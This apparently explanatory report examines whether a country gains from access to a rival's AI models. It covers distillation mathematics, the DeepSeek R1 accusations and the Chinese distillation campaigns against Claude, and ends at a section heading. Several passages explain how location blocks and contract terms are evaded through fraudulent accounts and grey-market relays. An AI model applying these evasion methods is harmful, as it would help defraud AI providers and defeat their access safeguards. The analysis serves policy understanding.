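# Whether access to an unfriendly rival's AI models can bring a country advantage

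## What access to a rival's AI model means

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI models, and each government regards the other as its main competitor in AI. A country that is behind, or fears falling behind, can try to gain something from the models its rival has already built. Its engineers can question those models, train their own models on the answers, download what the rival publishes, or steal what it keeps secret. The rival can refuse, cut off or tamper with much of this access. How much a country can gain depends on the kind of access it gets, what it hopes to do with that access, and how far behind it was to begin with.

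### Models, weights and who holds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model does not stay at the frontier for long. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models from a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types in. Developers find the weights by training, in which the program guesses the next piece of a text and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly so that the guess would have been better. This repeats over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on worked problems and human judgements. All this is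 expensive, but it produces a file that can fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up one or two terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough compute (chips, and the time to run them) can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file on its own servers or those of close partners. Outsiders use the model through a chat window or an API, which lets a program send questions to the model and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

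Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China as having gone "all in" on openness as a strategy, and counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. There are exceptions. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. But American laboratories can usually download the best Chinese models and examine how they work, while Chinese laboratories can only send queries to the best American ones, and are officially not allowed to do so.

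### Four kinds of access

Querying a model is the kind of access any paying customer has. The customer gets the model's full ability and needs no special chips, because the model runs in the developer's data centre. But the developer sees every question and can log it, refuse some subjects or close the account at any time. A government that asks a rival's model for help with a missile component also reveals something about the missile to the rival.

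A customer who saves a model's answers can use them to train another model. In this technique, called distillation, a "student" model learns to produce what the "teacher" would have produced. The student keeps what it has learned after the customer's account is closed. But the answers cover only the questions the customer asked. The most useful material is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, and the big developers of closed models mostly hide it or show only a summary. The student's developer also needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it.

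Holding the weights allows much more. The holder can run the model without being monitored, adapt it to a special purpose, train away its refusals and study its inner workings. Nothing the developer does later affects that copy, so it also misses the developer's improvements. One or two servers can run a large model for a small team of analysts, but running it for a whole economy takes data centres.

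Access can also mean knowing how the rival trained its model, including which data it used and in what proportions, which design changes helped, and which expensive experiments failed. This knowledge spreads through published papers, employees who change jobs, and sometimes stolen documents. It helps whoever has it build the next model, while the weights alone provide only an existing one. It also flows in both directions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that the whole industry has since adopted.

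Know-how is probably the hardest of these to turn into results, because it is of little use without the computing power to apply it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model of November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. If those estimates are roughly right, a Chinese laboratory with OpenAI's complete notes would still have needed about sixteen times the compute used for Kimi K2 Thinking to reproduce GPT-5.

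### What "advantage" can mean

A country can gain a modest kind of advantage by using the rival's model for its own work, such as writing software, translating, running experiments and looking for security holes. This leaves it better off than it would be without the model. It has not necessarily gained on the rival, which has the same model, usually had it earlier, and uses it without restrictions. To gain on the rival this way, the country would have to make better use of the model than its owner does.

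Narrowing the gap is more ambitious. It means bringing the country's own best model closer to the rival's, while overtaking means making it better than the rival's. Access helps much more with narrowing the gap, because a student model trained on a teacher model's answers sees only what the teacher can already do. To get past the teacher, the student's developer has to add something, such as better research, more compute, or training on answers from several teachers at once.

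A country may also want access to a rival's model so that it can learn what the model makes possible and prepare defences. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which the researchers could test without asking the company's permission. Firefox's maker publishes security fixes in the browser's source code some time before users receive them in an update. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment didn't make anyone's model more capable, but it gives a browser maker that knows about it a good reason to shorten the delay.

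### How large the gap is

How much access matters depends on the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities. The most useful single measure of that gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model.

It works a little like an IQ test. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, and a model of capability C should get a share of the questions right equal to

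1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so that a model far below the difficulty scores near zero, one far above it scores near 100%, and only the stretch in between separates models well. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the overlapping results of many models. The zero point is arbitrary. The scale is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores carry meaning. For a sense of size, when the index was new a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete.

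The scores that Epoch AI held on 1 September 2026 give these gaps between the best model of each country:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | InternLM-7B (102.2) | 24 |
| 30 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Qwen-14B (112.6) | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 7 |
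| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 11 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5 |

The gap widens when an American company releases a model and narrows when a Chinese company does, so its size depends heavily on the date chosen. It reached a well-known low in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and a lower one in late July 2025, when Alibaba came within 2.7 points. GPT-5 appeared two weeks later. The scores also change over time, because the whole set is re-estimated with every new test result. Epoch's figures from December 2025 put the November 2025 gap at 9 points, while its newer figures put it at 7. Each score also has a margin of error. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, is 159.3 to 165.8, and the interval for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, is 154.7 to 159.7,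 so the two overlap slightly.

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By that method, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

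The same method puts Kimi K3 a little over four months behind on the day of its release, since the top American score was last at Kimi K3's level in early March 2026. The rate of progress gives a similar estimate. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before answering) came out. At that rate, a 5-point rise takes a little over four months. By 1 September, no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3, and the lag had grown to almost six months.

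At that pace, if a country steals a frontier model's weights today and never improves the model, it will be about 14 points behind in a year, a wider gap than the table shows for any date since 2023.

On the index, America's lead halved in under three months but did not vanish, although the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) when Kimi K3 appeared. Axios reported that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months. As recently as April, the US government's testing body had placed DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind. Part of the apparent collapse comes from comparing different companies. DeepSeek's model was not the best Chinese model even in April, since Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored nearly two points higher on the index.

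The gap also varies by task, which a single number doesn't show. In a ranking of front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, people preferred Kimi K3's work to that of every other model tested. The Decoder reported that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with an average lag of four months for open-weight models in general during the first part of 2026.

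Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as The Next Web (2026) summarised it, puts the American lead at less than three percent. This figure comes from Arena, a site where visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 there and the top Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means very little, since Arena's scale, like the chess ratings it imitates, has no natural zero. By the usual chess formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That fairly reflects how similar two chatbots feel in ordinary conversation, but it is a poor guide to which of them can do difficult research.

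The ECI may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap is wider than the gap in scores.

### The ordinary barriers

American companies try to keep Chinese users from accessing their closed models by blocking access based on location and ownership, and by writing conditions into the contract.

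OpenAI never offered its services in mainland China, but developers there had long used its API through virtual private networks and resellers. In June 2024, OpenAI told them that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries and regions starting on 9 July. Within days, Chinese AI companies were offering discounts to the affected customers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, said that nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China, so they could still use the models despite OpenAI's block.

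Blocking users by location also doesn't stop a Chinese company from using a model through an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the customer itself operates. It argued that such companies may have to share data with their government or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Anthropic's models to advance their own through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

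OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contractually forbid customers everywhere to use their services to develop competing models. Although OpenAI and Anthropic give customers ownership of the answers, which they may publish, customers may not train a rival model on them. A company that breaks this condition risks losing its account and perhaps being sued. This is a serious threat to a firm with American customers and assets, but much less so to a laboratory that has neither.

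Someone prepared to lie can get around any of these measures without much difficulty. A location block checks internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details, and a grey-market relay, known in China as a transfer station, can supply acceptable ones while hiding the real user. The barriers do push the traffic out of sight and give the developer grounds for closing an account when it finds one. Open-weight models have hardly any barriers. Some come with licence conditions, but the file is available to download.

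### What decides a case

Whether access brings an advantage depends on whether the country can get it against the rival's will, how much capability comes with it, and whether the rival can later withdraw or spoil it. Using published weights requires no further consent, but getting an API account takes some deception, and secret weights have to be stolen. A complete set of weights provides far more capability than a few thousand saved answers from the same model. The rival can easily close an account or give worse answers to a customer it suspects, but it can't withdraw or alter a file the country has already downloaded.

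A country that obtains a rival's model usually still needs compute to run it, and people who know how to use that compute, before it can benefit. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025. They did not do so on the ECI, but the paper's main argument is about compute and does not depend on that forecast. The United States owns far more AI chips, and more advanced ones. If two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more copies, serve more users and try more experiments.

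## DeepSeek R1 and the training of models on a rival's answers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. American share prices fell sharply, and people argued over whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, a Chinese company had obtained much of what it needed to catch up through an ordinary API. The accusation is easier to judge with some knowledge of how this method, called distillation, works and how much student models have gained from it in experiments.

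### From saved answers to a new model

A developer who wants to distil a rival's model chooses prompts, sends them to that model, throws out the bad answers and trains their own model on the rest.

The choice of prompts matters because the student improves mostly at the tasks the prompts cover. In *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a study of possible defences, 10,000 prompts were enough: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended requests. A developer with too few prompts can have a model write more.

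Collecting the answers takes only an account and a short program. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it in every later training run. A former Alibaba engineer said this was the attraction for companies short of chips, in a Reuters review that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

Filtering is easy when a program can check the result, either by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes doing this with answers from an early version of R1. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and dropped those that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 worked solutions, to which it added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.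 An essay has no answer key, so the developer has to rely on people or another model to grade it.

This training step is called fine-tuning because the student model already works and the new examples only adjust it. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. That is over 3,000 times as many tokens as in the fine-tuning examples.

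### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

The standard version of the method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to shrink the company's own large networks, so they could see everything the teacher computed. A network gives each possible output i a raw score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

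q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so 70%, 20% and 10% become roughly 52%, 28% and 20% at T = 2. This makes the small probabilities easier to learn from, and they contain a lot of information. A network shown a photograph of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but it will give "carrot" a far smaller one, and the difference reflects what the network has learned about how things look.

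The student learns to match the whole list of probabilities. If p_i is the teacher's probability for output i and q_i is the student's, both at the same temperature, training makes this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i

When the right answers are known, the training objective includes a second term, with a lower weight, that rewards the student for giving them. The gradient from the teacher's probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/T² as the temperature T rises, so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to keep the two terms in balance.

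"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports experiments on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one number that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

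Someone distilling a rival's model usually can't do this, because the API returns text and keeps the probabilities hidden. What remains is to raise the student's probability for each token the teacher actually wrote. If x is the prompt and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a high", only three words can follow, and T is 1. With both losses, training changes each raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The targets are the teacher's probabilities when the student has the full list, but when it has only the text, the target is 1 for the word the teacher wrote, here "fever", and 0 for the others.

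| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the full probabilities | Push from the word "fever" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| temperature | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| pulse | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The first loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 0.93, and it can't fall below 0.80, which it reaches when the student matches the teacher. The second, text-only loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and it keeps falling until the student always writes "fever". Minimizing the text-only loss therefore lowers the student's probability for "temperature", even though it already matched the teacher's.

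This error averages out over enough answers. If the developer asked the same question many times, the teacher would write "fever" in 70% of cases, "temperature" in 20% and "pulse" in 10%, and the average pushes would be +0.20, 0 and −0.20. So hiding the probabilities makes distillation noisier and means it needs more queries, but doesn't prevent it.

The losses for the tokens in a longer answer add up. If the student gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the total loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22, or 1.02. A written-out solution to a mathematics problem contains hundreds or thousands of target tokens, while the final answer alone contains one or two. Developers of closed models hide reasoning traces for this reason. When Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers, the student's mathematics score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%.

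### What carries over to the student

Enthusiasm for distilling chatbots first spread in early 2023, when several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a Berkeley study, tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Paid raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

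Standard tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had improved the model's style. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and it usually used a list where ChatGPT did. Raters who weren't experts, or were in a hurry, mistook the confident tone for accuracy.

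Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on those raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model also helped far more than adding conversations. They think a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that a little fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

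In 2024 researchers had better base models to start from and a better model to supply the answers. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes two experiments with answers from OpenAI's o1 models. Newspaper accounts sometimes merge the two experiments. In one, the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of long solutions. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and o1-preview solved 12.

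The paper says its model surpassed o1-preview, which it did by one problem. But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21. The comparison also omits Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score before the training, so it doesn't show how much of the score of 13 was due to OpenAI's model.

The other experiment was small. The researchers picked about 5,000 of the o1 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them into Chinese, and trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples. The examples were all about mathematics, but the researchers tested the model on other subjects. Three experts graded its answers to 100 planning and advice questions, and the average score rose from 81.6 to 88 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. Its scores on three tests of factual knowledge fell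 by up to six points. The model had started to write as if it were using a search engine, and made up the results.

This fits what the Berkeley group found. Working through a problem in writing and checking for mistakes is a style that a student model can learn from a few thousand examples. But unlike an authoritative tone, this style also helps the model get more answers right, provided it already has the necessary knowledge.

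### How size and base model limit the gain

The R1 paper has the most useful data on this. Guo and colleagues trained six open models of different sizes on the same 800,000 examples and tested them on AIME, GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The scores are percentages.

| Student's base model | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
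|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student model gained far less from the same examples than the 14-billion-weight one did. Above that size the mathematics scores hardly change, and the 70-billion-weight Llama does slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size. The science scores keep rising with size, which makes sense if they depend more on knowledge from pre-training. No student matched the teacher's score on any of the three tests.

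The 1.5-billion-weight student also shows that a single test can be misleading. It beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME, 28.9 to 16.0, but scored about half as high as Claude on GPQA Diamond. It had learned contest mathematics and little else. Chinese developers also seem to use American models' answers to teach narrow skills. In a project published in February 2026 and included in the Reuters review, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model one skill, dividing programming work among several AI agents.

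Guo and colleagues also tested whether the 32-billion-weight model could have done as well without learning from R1. They trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the version trained to copy R1's solutions. It scored lower on the other tests too, and its training took more computation than the copying did.

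This is the best argument for distillation for a country that is behind. But if copying works better than reinforcement learning in a mid-sized model, it also raises the awkward question of whether DeepSeek copied too when it made R1.

### The accusations against DeepSeek

In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, saw people they believed were connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When R1 appeared, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect American models' outputs and used third-party relays to get around its blocks. These accounts come from Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*,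 an article in favour of sanctions. Anthropic made its own accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies that same month.

It seems quite likely that people at DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's models. But in Just Security's account, nobody says how many they collected or traces them into R1 in particular. A company can collect a rival's answers for many purposes, such as comparing models, grading its own models or training a product it never releases.

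Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' output. The denial appeared in documents released alongside the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The paper states that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained only on plain web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek maintains that it did not include such answers on purpose.

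By 2024 any company that trained on the open web would have picked up some of ChatGPT's writing. Those pages can't have taught DeepSeek's model to reason like o1, because its training text stops in July 2024 and OpenAI released o1 that September. To rule out o1's influence, the paper also reports a test on a 7-billion-weight Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, before o1's release. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22.3% on AIME, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9%.

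Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and one of Nature's reviewers, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. That is fair as far as the method goes, but the company hasn't released its training data, so outsiders have only its word for where the examples came from.

### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

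Much of the suspicion came from R1's reported training cost. Newspapers and politicians repeated that it was under $6 million, far less than American companies were spending, and copying seemed an obvious explanation.

The figure is for V3, the general chatbot that DeepSeek released a month before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips for training V3, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this sum covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the sum is based on an assumed rent, it also doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for a cluster of 2,048 chips or for its staff.

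Guo and colleagues put R1's training at 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000, which led to a second round of headlines, this time about a $300,000 model. R1 is V3-Base with further training, so its cost should include V3's, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. That total excludes the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

The number is believable within those limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model with V3's size and amount of training text and got 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper concluded that DeepSeek's model still followed the usual relation between size, data and cost.

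The breakdown is also evidence against copying as an explanation for the price. Pre-training took 2.664 million of V3's GPU hours. The stage in which a developer would normally use a teacher model's answers took 5,000 hours and cost $10,000. Even if DeepSeek had used only OpenAI's answers in that stage, the bill would have been about the same. If copying saved DeepSeek money, it did so on things the bill doesn't include, such as paying people to write examples, or by producing a better model for the same money.

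### What R1 owed to its own reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's best evidence that it didn't need o1's answers is a model called R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues started with V3-Base and gave it problems with known answers and a simple instruction to write out its reasoning before the result. They gave it no worked solutions from people or other models.

For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and added a second reward, with the same weight, for keeping to the format. The training then compared each attempt with the other 15:

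A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the mean score, ignoring format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt is then valued at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

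R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, close to o1's 79.2%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to go back and correct itself, although nobody had shown it how. The training only worked with a strong base model. In DeepSeek's early trials, models of 7 and 16 billion weights repeated themselves and made no real progress on AIME, presumably because they produced too few good attempts to learn from.

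R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese and was poor at following instructions. To make R1, the researchers took R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite a few thousand of them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on those. They then put the resulting model through further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, was 87.6%, up from 24.7%.

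So R1 could already do the reasoning that drew attention in January 2025 before DeepSeek gave it examples to imitate. The later stages of training mostly improved the style of its answers, which was the easiest thing to copy in the Berkeley experiments. If DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, it most likely did so in these stages. Without those answers, R1 would probably have been somewhat less polished and taken somewhat longer to develop. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes a similar view, attributing R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also calls for sanctions on Chinese laboratories that obtain answers by fraud.

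DeepSeek did benefit from OpenAI's release of o1, which showed that a model could be trained to reason at length and that the results were worth the effort. No access rule could have prevented this benefit. A laboratory that knows an approach works takes much less risk when it commits its computing chips to it.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model is always bounded by its teacher, and that a laboratory that relies on distillation will neglect the research that would let it lead. The mathematics seems to support the first claim, since the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The results above seem to support it too, since every student of R1 performed worse than R1. But those students had at most about a tenth as many weights as R1, so the results don't show how a student of the same size would perform.

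Even a model trained only to imitate can do somewhat better than a single teacher model. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks and distilled their averaged predictions into one network of the same size. A single network trained in the usual way identified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the student 60.8%. Filtering the teacher's answers can have a similar effect. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on a given attempt, but 90% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who asks it each problem 64 times and keeps only the correct solutions gets a better set of answers than R1 usually writes.

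Reinforcement learning can go further because it rewards correct answers, whether or not the teacher would have written them. DeepSeek's own sequence of models is a reasonable test of this, with R1-Zero as the teacher. After training on the first few thousand rewritten solutions, the student scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. A round of reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%, and after the remaining stages the final model, R1, reached 79.8%. R1 was also well ahead of R1-Zero in competitive programming, with a rating of 2,029 against 1,444, but it scored four points lower on GPQA Diamond. The student and teacher came from the same base model and the same company, which makes this easier than learning from a rival's model, but the procedure does not depend on who owns the teacher.

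The two methods also work well together, because reinforcement learning needs a model that is right some of the time, and distillation is a quick way to get one. Guo and colleagues expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve their six distilled models, but they left that experiment to others.

A student model can surpass its teacher, at least in mathematics and programming. It is less likely to do so where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek found that when a second model did the grading, long training raised R1's grades while its real performance got worse, so it limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps. Even within programming, R1 hardly improved on V3 in work on large software projects, because the tests ran so slowly.

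Surpassing a particular teacher model is also easier than surpassing the company that made it. OpenAI can run reinforcement learning on its own models too, from a stronger starting point and with more chips. By the time a student model catches up with its teacher, the teacher's developer usually has a newer model.

People still disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese companies' work called it one factor among several, as AsiaOne reported. The published evidence on R1 favours the second view.

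## The campaigns against Claude and the making of Kimi K3

Nobody who accused DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models had said how many answers it collected. In 2026 American companies began to publish such counts, and in July the White House said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had been trained on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claims this specific are easier to test, because anyone can check the arithmetic and the dates.

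### What the American companies disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It called these distillation campaigns, in which a developer covertly collects a closed model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

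MiniMax targeted Claude's skill at programming and at using software tools over many steps. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot targeted similar skills, along with data analysis, working with images and operating a computer, and later tried to extract Claude's reasoning traces.

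DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller but more varied. The company had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Such grades can extend R1's method to subjects where no program can check the result. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

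Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. SCSP, an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the counts are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

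OpenAI and Google made less detailed disclosures at about the same time. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, OpenAI reported attempts to recreate its whole training process. Google gave a much smaller number, more than 100,000 prompts, for an attempt to clone its Gemini chatbot, according to an NBC News story cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026).

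In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic said they had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The operators wanted help with software engineering, agentic reasoning and tasks that take many steps. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The numbers grew again in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure. Alibaba's June and September totals overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day and the September figure 1.6 million. Either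 Alibaba sped up after the accusation, or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the saved reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build training environments and research new model designs. This is ordinary use of a good programming assistant, and it would have helped Alibaba even if they had saved none of its answers.

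### Transfer stations

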